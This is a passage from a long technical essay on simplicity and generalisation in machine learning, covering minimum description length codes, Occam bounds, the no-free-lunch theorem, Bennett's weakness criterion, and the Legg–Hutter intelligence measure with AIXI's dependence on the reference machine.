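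A plain two-part code is far too long to be useful here. A network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32,000 kilobits, about 200 times as many as encoding the CIFAR-10 labels without a model. Even published methods for shrinking networks left more than 14,000 kilobits of parameters on CIFAR-10.

The variational code saves bits by describing each parameter as a range of values, and wider ranges need fewer bits. With it, Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels to between 22 and 24 kilobits on MNIST and 89 kilobits on CIFAR-10, but the network with the shortest code on CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 70% of new pictures correctly. CompressARC, a more recent program for visual puzzles, also uses a neural network to search for short codes.

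With the prequential code, Alice and Bob agree on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels without a model. Both then train the same network on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. After each block, they retrain on everything sent so far. Sending all the labels took 4.1 kilobits on MNIST and 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and the final networks correctly classified 99.5% and 93.3% of test pictures. A network with many parameters can therefore still compress data well.

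Networks of this kind can also memorise completely random labels, but they cannot compress them. Blier and Ollivier's theorem implies that any code fixed in advance has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on such labels. Code length therefore separates learning from memorising in cases where training accuracy does not.

The figures leave out the bits needed to tell Bob the network design and training procedure, both of which people had developed through long experience with pictures. The code also penalises networks that learn slowly at first. The best CIFAR-10 network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 pictures, but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Switching between models as the data grow reduces this penalty.

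*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) used code length to study what a language model represents. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's internal activations. High accuracy may only mean that the probe memorised the answers. To check for this, Voita and Titov compared real parts of speech with a control task that gave each word a random tag.

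At the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the probe was misleadingly more accurate on the random tags (96.3% of words) than on the real ones (93.7%). The prequential code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code gave similar results and also removed unneeded neurons from the probe. Of the 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, it kept 33 to 75 for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones, because a small probe could express the pattern in the real tags but memorising the random ones took a larger probe.

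### What researchers have done since

The networks in both papers are long outdated, but researchers still use the prequential code, now often to estimate how much a network has learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures the description length of the trained model as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. For example, if the first 1,000 labels take 3.3 bits each, the next 9,000 take 1.5 and the last 40,000 take 0.7, the total is 44,800 bits. If the final model could encode all 50,000 labels at 0.5 bits each, or 25,000 bits, the remaining 19,800 bits count as the description of the model.

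The result depends on whether the final loss is measured on training data or test data. A network that has memorised random labels has a training loss near zero, so subtracting that loss leaves nearly the whole code as model description. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) subtracts the test loss instead. The memorising network does no better than chance on test data, so little or none of the code remains after the subtraction.

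Blier and Ollivier had suggested that the prequential code contains a description of the network, since Bob ends up with the same parameters as Alice. But all the bits Alice sends encode labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the argument precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They proved that the expected regret is at least the description length of the parameters, in a code based on how the trained parameters vary with the labels. The theorem needs a condition that nobody can check directly for deep networks. The condition fails if the network fits its training data badly, or if it memorises so strongly that the parameters almost reveal the labels.

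Yang and colleagues then trained 540 image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, varying their depth and training settings, and compared the regret with the generalisation gap (the difference between performance on training data and on new data). The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for an older measure that estimates how much information the parameters hold about the training set. Correlations were also strong in a smaller test of 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Three of those networks, all of which had fitted their training data badly, had negative regret, even though a description length cannot be negative.

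This is good evidence that regret tracks generalisation in small image networks, but the link partly follows from how regret is defined. The prequential code adds up losses on images the network has not yet trained on, and regret subtracts the loss on images it has trained on, which is close to the definition of the generalisation gap. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but for deterministic training it can never exclude an error rate of 100%. Their proof counts the bits needed to list which examples were in the training set, and a description containing that list could be right on every training example and wrong on every other example. They leave language models to future work.

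Others want to use description length as the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) looks for such objectives for transformers, the networks behind most language models. The measures it builds on compress at least as well as any other, up to an additive constant that may be large, as in the invariance theorem.

### When every candidate is wrong

Rissanen wanted a method that makes sense even if none of the models is true. Grünwald and Langford showed in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a common form of two-part MDL can fail in that situation, however much data it gets.

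They imagine an endless list of classifiers. One is good and misclassifies, say, 20% of examples. All the others are bad and misclassify 35%. The bad classifiers are always right on the 30% of examples that are easy, and on the rest each in effect guesses at random, independently of the others.

In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. Any given bad classifier has only a 2^−7,000 chance of guessing all of these correctly, but the list of bad classifiers is infinite, and one of the first 2^7,000 or so has probably done it. This classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, so its message consists of little more than its position in the list, which takes about 7,000 bits. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but stating where its roughly 2,000 mistakes are takes about 7,200. MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, which gets 35% of new examples wrong. More data don't help,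 because both messages grow in proportion and another lucky classifier replaces the last. When the best classifier has an error rate of 20%, the error rate of MDL's choice can come arbitrarily close to 36%.

The theorem that MDL finds the true source doesn't apply here, because none of the classifiers on the list is the true source. The code assumes that a given classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example, which is false for all of them. MDL does find the shorter message, but message length is only a proxy for the error rate, and in this case the classifier with the shorter message doesn't have the lower error rate.

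Grünwald and Langford's example needs infinitely many classifiers and a prior that falls slowly along the list. With a finite list, enough data would identify every bad classifier. They also concede that people have mostly used this way of turning classifiers into probabilities for classifiers with graded outputs, whereas theirs answer only yes or no. The example shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how often.

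For a repair, they turn to an existing result called the Occam's razor bound. It scores each classifier c by

share of mistakes + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m),

where P(c) is its prior probability and m is the number of examples. The lucky classifier has no mistakes, but its tiny prior probability gives it a score of about 0.49. If the good classifier has a prior probability of one half, it scores about 0.22 and wins. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule approaches the lowest error rate available on the list, whether or not any of the models is true. It still gives more weight to classifiers with short descriptions, but it minimises a bound on the error rate instead of the length of a message.

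## Experiments on whether simpler hypotheses generalise better

A simpler bound, related to the one Grünwald and Langford used to repair MDL, applies to learners that make no mistakes on their training data. Anselm Blumer and three colleagues introduced it in *Occam's razor* (1987), which showed that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is also a reliable way of learning to predict. Machine-learning researchers have often cited this as a proof of Occam's razor. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't settle whether simpler hypotheses predict better, so people have also tested that by experiment.

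### The Occam bound

Suppose someone fixes a list of N hypotheses before seeing any data, and a learner finds one on the list that classifies all m training examples correctly. The examples are a random sample of the cases the learner will face later. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, give a short proof that this hypothesis is probably a good one:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if it misclassifies more than a share ε of new cases. A bad hypothesis gets any one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m.
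2. There are at most N bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is below N(1 − ε)^m, which is less than N × e^(−εm).
3. This chance is at most δ if m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε. With that many examples, a hypothesis that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

To apply this to code lengths, suppose the hypotheses have codes of up to 100 bits, and no code is the beginning of another. There are then at most 2^100 hypotheses, and ln 2^100 is about 69.3. For an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so (69.3 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 1,480, examples are enough. Raising the limit on code length by one bit adds about 14 examples, and raising the confidence to 99.9% adds about 46.

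The bound also links generalisation to compression. A list of 1,480 yes-or-no labels takes 1,480 bits, and the 100-bit hypothesis reproduces all of them. If we ignore the small term for confidence, a hypothesis of ℓ bits that fits m examples has an error rate of at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ/m). This limit is 7% if the hypothesis is a tenth as long as the list, 29% if it is half as long, and 50% if it is equally long. Random guessing would also give an expected error rate of 50%.

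### Short hypotheses or a short list?

As Kelly observed of such theorems, the proof requires the list of hypotheses to be short, but the hypotheses themselves can be long. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi numbers all possible rules and allows only those whose number is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 200 examples there are 46 such primes, so the list has 46 rules. The chance that some rule on the list has an error rate of 5% or more and still fits every example is at most 46 × 0.95^200, or 0.16%. Yet the last rule's number is so large that the count of its digits is itself a 458-digit number.

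Shalizi adds that a random list of about the same size would work equally well. Most rules on a random list have no short description, which answers the objection that "rule number 199^(199^199)" is itself a short description. Judea Pearl had seen in 1978, nine years before Blumer's paper, that such results don't depend on simplicity. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, he says its role "was only incidental to the analysis".

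In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proposed an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses and needs no more data than an ordinary Occam algorithm. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, because one can always make a description longer. But they accept his main point, that any small enough list of hypotheses works if it contains the true rule.

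Their own case for short hypotheses is practical. A learner who knows nothing about the true rule cannot tell whether an arbitrary small list of hypotheses contains it. But there are finitely many codes of each length, so a learner who tries codes in order of length, starting from zero, will eventually reach the true rule. This is an advantage over a single arbitrary list, but any other way of numbering the hypotheses would provide it too.

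### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a result now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are eight objects, each with a yes-or-no label, and a learner sees the labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two, and all four fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both labels right in one case, exactly one right in two cases, and both wrong in one case, so its average score across the four is 50%. A learner that prefers simple rules, one that prefers complicated rules and one that tosses a coin all get this average, and the same is true for any number of objects.

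The no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with the Occam bound. The theorem averages over all possible labellings, while the bound concerns a learner that has found a short hypothesis that fits. Almost no labelling has such a hypothesis. If the labels of 1,480 different cases came from coin tosses, the chance that any of the 2^100 hypotheses fitted them all would be at most 2^100 / 2^1,480, or 2^−1,380.

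The theorem rules out a universal argument for the razor. As the computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out in 1999, for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is. People who prefer simple hypotheses are therefore relying on something about the problems they meet, or on a reason other than accuracy.

### Sterkenburg's defence and a decision-theoretic objection

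Sterkenburg offers a reason to prefer simplicity that doesn't require the world to be simple. The argument is that a learner's success on its training data is informative about its performance on new data only if the class of rules it chooses from is rigid. Sterkenburg measures rigidity with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. Straight lines on a plane can divide three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

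VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are sets of points of every size on which a fast enough wave can match any labels. VC dimension also avoids the grue problem for hypotheses, because translating the rules into another language changes their lengths but not which labellings they can produce.

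If a class has VC dimension d, the gap between training error and true risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

for every rule in the class at once. If d is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. Sterkenburg calls his argument "means-ends". People should want a guarantee that training error indicates true risk. They can have one only if the class is simple in this sense, and a simpler class gives a stronger guarantee. They should therefore keep the class as simple as their knowledge of the problem allows.

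The last condition matters because the simplest class contains only one rule and leaves nothing to learn. The guarantee is also only that the learner will probably find nearly the best rule in the class, which may still be a bad rule. Sterkenburg admits that deep learning fits the argument poorly, since its practitioners start from very flexible classes. His 2026 paper extends the argument to regularisation, in which a learner searches many classes at once and adds a penalty to the training error of each rule. The penalty is larger when the smallest class containing the rule has a higher VC dimension, and smaller when the user gave that class more weight in advance. For example, the user might give polynomials of degree n a weight of 2^−n. The extended argument applies more widely, but the user still has to choose the classes and the weights.

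In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) use decision theory to object to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg doesn't claim that they are, so this part of the objection doesn't apply to his argument. But Dominitz and Manski also ask why anyone should settle on one hypothesis. A person who has to act can list every state of the world consistent with the evidence and compare how each action would turn out in all of them.

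This matters most when the data are unrepresentative. Recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%. If 2% of people respond and 60% of those favour a candidate, support among everyone the pollster contacted could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%. Polling more people in the same way doesn't narrow the range. Pollsters can get a figure of 60% by making the usual simple assumption that people who don't respond resemble those who do, but nothing in the data supports that assumption. A learner trained on respondents could have an excellent guarantee and still be badly wrong about everyone else. Sterkenburg explicitly assumes random sampling from the right population, so the objection limits where his argument applies but doesn't refute it.

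### Decision trees

Experimenters have mostly tested a cruder version of the razor, the claim that of two rules with the same training error, the shorter will do better on new cases. Many early tests used decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether a fish is longer than 40 centimetres, and has a label at the end of each branch.

Geoffrey Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence Against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996) tested whether simpler decision trees generalise better by enlarging trees without changing their fit to the training data. He started with trees from C4.5, then a standard learning program. Suppose a tree labels every long fish a seabass, but all the long fish in the training pictures were pale. If the training cases most similar to a long, dark fish were dark fish of other species, Webb's procedure would add a question about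 colour and label long, dark fish "other". The procedure relabels only regions that contain no training examples, so the training error stays the same. On average, over a variety of standard learning tasks, the larger trees were more accurate on new cases.

Webb's experiment is strong evidence against choosing the smaller of two trees just because it is smaller. It doesn't show that complexity itself helps, because Webb chose which questions to add by assuming that similar objects usually belong to the same class. That assumption could also be called a preference for simplicity, measured by how smoothly the labels vary instead of by how many questions the tree contains. The experiment therefore leaves open whether some other measure of simplicity would predict generalisation better than tree size.

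In 1994, Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani built every decision tree that fitted the training data for several small problems and compared the trees' sizes with their accuracy on test data. On many of the problems, the smallest trees were on average less accurate than slightly larger ones.

Domingos reviewed this and other evidence in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999). He accepted choosing a simple model because it is easier to understand, but he concluded that the razor fails as a guide to accuracy, both in theory and in practice. For instance, committees of many trees are far more complex than a single tree and usually predict better. He thought overfitting comes largely from trying many hypotheses, since one is then likely to fit by luck, rather than from the complexity of the chosen hypothesis.

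Penalising size can still help. Pruning a decision tree, which removes branches that rest on a few noisy examples, often improves accuracy. But Cullen Schaffer showed in 1993 that pruning, like any other bias, raises accuracy on some problems and lowers it on others.

### Neural networks

Neural networks seemed to be an even clearer counterexample. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the network still learned every training label, but on test pictures it did no better than the 10% expected by chance. With the true labels, and with none of the usual regularisation, it classified about 86% of test pictures correctly. A class of rules that can match 50,000 random labels is too flexible for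 the VC guarantee to be useful, yet the network generalised well. Penalties against complexity could not be the main reason, because the researchers had switched them off.

Making networks larger often improved how well they generalised. In one set of experiments in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data.

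These results show that the number of parameters is a poor measure of simplicity for networks, but not whether the function a trained network computes is simple. A network with a million parameters can compute a function as simple as "always answer yes", and many different settings of the parameters will produce it. Chris Mingard and colleagues studied this question in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), using problems small enough to analyse almost completely. The inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits, and a function gives each one a yes or a no, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

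Almost all these functions are complicated. At most about one in 130 million has a description of 100 bits or fewer in any given code. If a learner sees the answers for 64 inputs, 2^64 functions still fit, and picking one at random averages 50% accuracy on the other inputs, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. But when Mingard and colleagues gave networks random parameters, the networks produced simple functions far more often than complicated ones. They estimated simplicity by how well a standard compression method shortened the list of 128 answers, because they could not compute Kolmogorov complexity.

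The experimenters then varied how widely the networks' initial parameters were spread, which changes the strength of the bias towards simple functions. Networks with a strong bias generalised well when the target function was simple. Networks with a weaker bias fitted the training data equally well but generalised worse on the same functions. The bias helped little when the target function was complicated. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation between size and accuracy, because they changed the bias directly and saw generalisation change with it.

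The networks favour simple hypotheses without always choosing the shortest. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe this bias as counterbalancing the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. There are roughly 2^K functions with a shortest description of K bits. If each has a probability of about 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The far more numerous complex functions then don't swamp the simple ones, but remain possible if the data require them. Solomonoff's prior has a similar shape, but in networks nobody chose the probabilities to produce it. They result from the way networks turn parameters into functions.

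Training may add to the effect. Ren (2025) reports in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that networks learn simpler and more structured mappings faster than complicated ones. Ren explains this by how training on one example influences the network's answers to others. If the examples share a pattern, learning one helps with the rest.

A bias towards simple functions is useful only if real-world problems are simple. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that they are in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023). They found that networks designed for images could also compress the labels of datasets from seemingly unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models with random parameters tended to generate sequences of low complexity. They concluded that real data and neural networks both tend towards low complexity, so one kind of network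 can work in many fields even though its average performance over all possible problems is no better than guessing.

Researchers collect and publish datasets partly because they expect the labels to be predictable, so a survey of published datasets will make the world look more orderly than it is. The conclusion is still plausible for the problems people try to solve with machine learning.

### The shortest rule against the weakest

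In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that simplicity is the wrong proxy for generalisation. He recommends choosing the rule that fits the data while excluding the fewest possibilities, and writes that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary". A short statement can be very specific, as with "All things are blue crabs", which rules out almost everything in five words.

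In his system, a vocabulary is a finite list of facts that can be true or false, and a statement is a set of facts that can be true together. A statement's length is the number of facts in it. Its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain it, so a weak statement is compatible with many outcomes. One of his proofs uses an example with six possible outcomes, each described by some of eleven lettered facts. The known task covers outcomes 1, 2 and 4, of which 1 and 4 are correct.

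| Outcome | Known task | Does rule "z" allow it? | Does rule "j and k" allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong | No | No |
| 3 | Not covered | No | No |
| 4 | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Not covered | No | Yes |
| 6 | Not covered | No | Yes |

Both rules fit perfectly. "z" is shorter because it states one fact instead of two, but "j and k" is weaker because it allows four outcomes instead of two. Minimising description length therefore leads to "z", while Bennett chooses "j and k".

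Bennett claims to prove that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest rule has the best chance of also being right for a larger task that includes the known one. In the example, outcomes 3, 5 and 6 are new, and the correct ones among them could form any of eight sets, including the empty set. His formula counts the sets that contain only outcomes the rule allows. There are four for "j and k" and one for "z", which gives probabilities of 4/8 and 1/8.

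This count overstates the chance that weak rules are right. By Bennett's own definition, a rule is right for a task only if it allows all the correct outcomes that the task covers and none of the wrong ones. If the larger task covers all six outcomes, "j and k" is right only if 5 and 6 are correct and 3 is wrong, and "z" is right only if all three are wrong, so each rule matches one of the eight sets. In any other task, too, a rule matches exactly one set of correct outcomes among those the task covers. If all the sets are equally likely, the two rules have the same chance of being right, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

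Weakness can help if we assume more about tasks. For example, if every new situation has at least one correct outcome, "z" must fail on the new cases, because it allows no outcome there. That assumption is reasonable, but it restricts which tasks can occur, so tasks are no longer all equally likely. Bennett (2024) defends equal likelihood in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* on the ground that the environment is impartial between goals. But people and animals do not face a random sample of all conceivable tasks, and if Goldblum and colleagues are right, the tasks they do face are mostly orderly.

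### Bennett's arithmetic experiment

Bennett's experimental evidence doesn't depend on the proof. He compared the two ways of choosing a rule on binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four of output. There are 16 possible inputs, so each operation gives 16 strings of eight bits. In each trial, a program deleted the bit at the same randomly chosen position in every string. A learner saw some of the complete strings and had to find a rule that restored the missing bit. Bennett then took the weakest and the shortest rules that fitted the examples, and counted how often each produced exactly the right set of 16 strings.

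| Examples shown | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 16 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 of 16 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 of 16 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did better in every row, and with 14 examples the difference is much larger than the margins of error. The weakest rule succeeded 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest, an improvement of 10% to 400%, which Bennett's later paper misstates as 110–500%. Both ends of this range are uncertain. The factor of 1.1 comes from success rates of 11% and 10%, each with a margin of about four percentage points. The factor of 5 comes from rates of 5% and 1%, and since Bennett ran at most 256 trials per setting, that is at most about 13 successes against 3. The other four comparisons gave factors of two to three, which is a fairer summary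 of the result.

Bennett also measured what share of the 16 correct strings each rule allowed, and the weakest rule again scored higher. This measure is less informative because it doesn't penalise rules for allowing wrong strings, so a rule that allowed every string would get a perfect score.

The experiment is too small and specialised to show that weakness is a better criterion than simplicity in general. Addition and multiplication are two very orderly tasks, not a random sample of all tasks, so the results cannot test the assumption behind the proof. Bennett measured length in one particular logical notation, and a different rule could have been shortest in another. He suggests that training neural networks for weakness might make them more reliable, but the experiment involved no neural networks. The experiment does provide a clear case in which the shortest rule that fits is a poor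 choice.

### Why simplicity and generalisation still go together

Bennett also argues that simplicity belongs to the form of a rule, meaning how someone writes it down, while generalisation belongs to its function, meaning what it allows and forbids. In the example with six outcomes, adding a word w that means "j and k" would make the weaker rule as short as "z" without changing which outcomes it allows. With a word for every possible set of states of the world, people could write every rule as a single word, but the rules would still differ in how well they generalise. This fits with a proof by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, on which Bennett builds, that the performance of an ideal simplicity-seeking agent depends on its reference machine.

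Yet simple rules often generalise better in practice, and Bennett explains this by confounding. People who travel to hospital by ambulance are more likely to die than people who don't, mainly because severe injuries lead to both ambulance rides and deaths. Similarly, he argues, weakness leads to both short forms and good generalisation. Any physical system has room for only a finite vocabulary. Rules that apply widely end up short because engineers who design programming languages give short forms to the operations that are useful in the most situations, and natural selection favours organisms whose internal "vocabularies" do the same.

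This account plausibly explains why code length works as a proxy in familiar languages and why it can fail in contrived ones such as the language of grue. But it doesn't make weakness independent of language. Bennett measures weakness by counting statements in a chosen vocabulary, so adding words can change the count and even the ranking of two rules. He has argued for the account but hasn't tested it. One test would be to repeat the arithmetic experiment with the same tasks in several vocabularies, including some in which widely applicable rules take many words to write. If he is right, the advantage of short rules should shrink or reverse in those vocabularies, while weak rules should still generalise well.

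## The Legg–Hutter measure of universal intelligence

Bennett builds on a proof by Leike and Hutter about agents, which choose actions as well as make predictions. Scoring an agent requires measuring what it achieves. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do this for any agent, whether a fly, a person or a program. Drawing on definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula in which program length determines how much each environment counts.

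### From goals to a formula

Legg and Hutter use numerical rewards to give an agent its goal, because an examiner can't explain a goal in words to a simple program or a dog. People who test animals use food for the same reason. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then chooses an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins on each turn and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. The environment includes the payment rule as well as the coins, so it also sets the goal.

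The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E, and

- π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far;
- μ is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward in the same way;
- E contains every computable environment that never pays more than 1 in total;
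- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, measured on the reference machine.

Legg and Hutter average an agent's performance over all environments because a single environment can punish a good decision. They imagine a questioner who points to $10 notes one at a time and hands over each note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who does so on that turn. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. The list of environments is infinite, so, as with an infinite list of hypotheses, the weights can't all be equal. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor. Dominitz and Manski, whose objection to Occam's razor extends to these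 weights, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by performance in many environments.

As in Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of 30 bits counts about a millionth as much as one of 10 bits. There are more environments at greater lengths, but the weights sum to at most 1, so a finite list of the simplest environments determines the score to any desired accuracy. A weak agent that makes lucky early choices in a few of these simple environments can therefore gain a lead that a better agent never makes up in harder ones.

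Complexity differs from difficulty. An environment full of intricate detail is complex, but it is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. A basic program that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. Its weakness shows in an environment like a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn, while climbing gives none at first but eight times as much on the next turn. The table program usually rests, but a program that plans two turns ahead climbs, so it scores higher. These rankings are sensible, but Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to work out which of two more complicated agents scores higher,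 and they don't know whether a human would beat some existing learning algorithms.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents. On one machine, the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and the shortest for B is 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, so it scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231. On another machine, the two lengths are swapped.

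| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A has 2 bits and B has 5 | Score if A has 5 bits and B has 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

The ranking reverses even though the agents and their results are the same in both cases. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this can happen. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among those to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

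The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) how large the effect can be without such a restriction. For any environment, such as chess, one can build a machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces that environment and every other program starts with ten extra 0s. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. An agent's score is half its result at chess plus at most 0.001 for everything else, which puts Deep Blue close to the top.

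### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent that maximises this measure. AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. It begins by giving each environment a probability based on 2^−K(μ), and on each turn it does three things:

1. It updates the probabilities on the latest observation and reward, as Solomonoff's method does.
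2. For each action it could take now, it works through every possible future, including its own later choices, and calculates the expected total reward.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries an unfamiliar action if the chance of a large reward later outweighs the reward it gives up now.

AIXI has the highest score by construction, because it maximises the quantity that the measure is defined as, the expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to the weights. It need not be the best agent in any particular environment, and a specialised chess program may well beat it at chess. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model and not with the finished model.

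No program can run AIXI, because the weights are incomputable. Even if someone supplied the weights, working through all possible futures would be intractable.

### Why AIXI can fail to learn

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually learn to act well in any computable environment, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it does not. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including poor ones.

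Suppose an agent has two buttons and the chosen policy is always to press the left one. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent presses left. If it ever presses right, it gets no reward from then on, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a machine on which the program for this environment is so short that the environment outweighs the usual mixture by, say, 100 to 1.

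On this machine, AIXI gives a probability of 100/101 to the hypothesis that pressing right leads to hell. Even if pressing right would otherwise earn the maximum of 1, its expected reward is at most 1/101, just under 0.01. AIXI therefore presses left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The two hypotheses make identical predictions while it presses left, so its experience can't change the 100-to-1 odds, even if pressing right would in fact earn the maximum every time.

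Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI do worse than random guessing, even at prediction. If each correct bit earns a reward and the policy is to get only every third bit right, AIXI will still follow the policy. AIXI does predict well if it maximizes only the next reward, because later losses then don't affect its choices.

A second construction, the indifference prior, works when the agent has a fixed lifetime. Every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Because AIXI gives all such strings equal probability, every action looks equally good to it throughout its lifetime. The machine that defines this prior is contrived, because each of its programs must have at least as many bits as the agent has turns.

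The invariance theorem applies to these machines too, but it limits differences in program length, not losses of reward. In the example with two buttons, seven extra bits are enough to run any program for the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. For Solomonoff's predictor, seven bits raise the bound on total squared error by only about 2.4. A predictor observes the next emerald's colour whatever it predicted, so it soon gets evidence against a bad prior. AIXI observes only the results of its own actions. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what another policy would have earned, so the same seven bits can make it permanently lose nearly all the available reward.

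### What this means for the measure

Leike and Hutter also kept AIXI fixed and changed the machine used for scoring. A machine can put 99% of the weight on an environment that gives no reward to an agent that starts with the same action as AIXI, and the maximum reward to any other agent. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also proved that any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

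Changing the machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents that ever earn different rewards, as it does in the table. An agent would rank higher than another on every machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when all computable environments count. Wherever two agents first choose differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice for ever and punishes the other's, and another environment does the opposite. Hibbard's construction can give most of the weight to either environment.

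Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is relative to the choice of machine. Their proofs show that the measure depends on the machine despite being called universal, so anyone who reports a score has to say which machine they used. The proofs use machines designed to cause problems, so they don't show that ordinary machines give absurd rankings.

### Attempts to choose a better machine

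Hibbard's own remedy was to give up some abstraction and base the measure on an ordinary numerical programming language. Such languages have built-in arithmetic, and people describe the physical world largely with numbers, so environments like ours would have short programs. This openly biases the measure towards our world, which would be a drawback if it were meant for any possible world but makes sense for judging how machines will do in ours.

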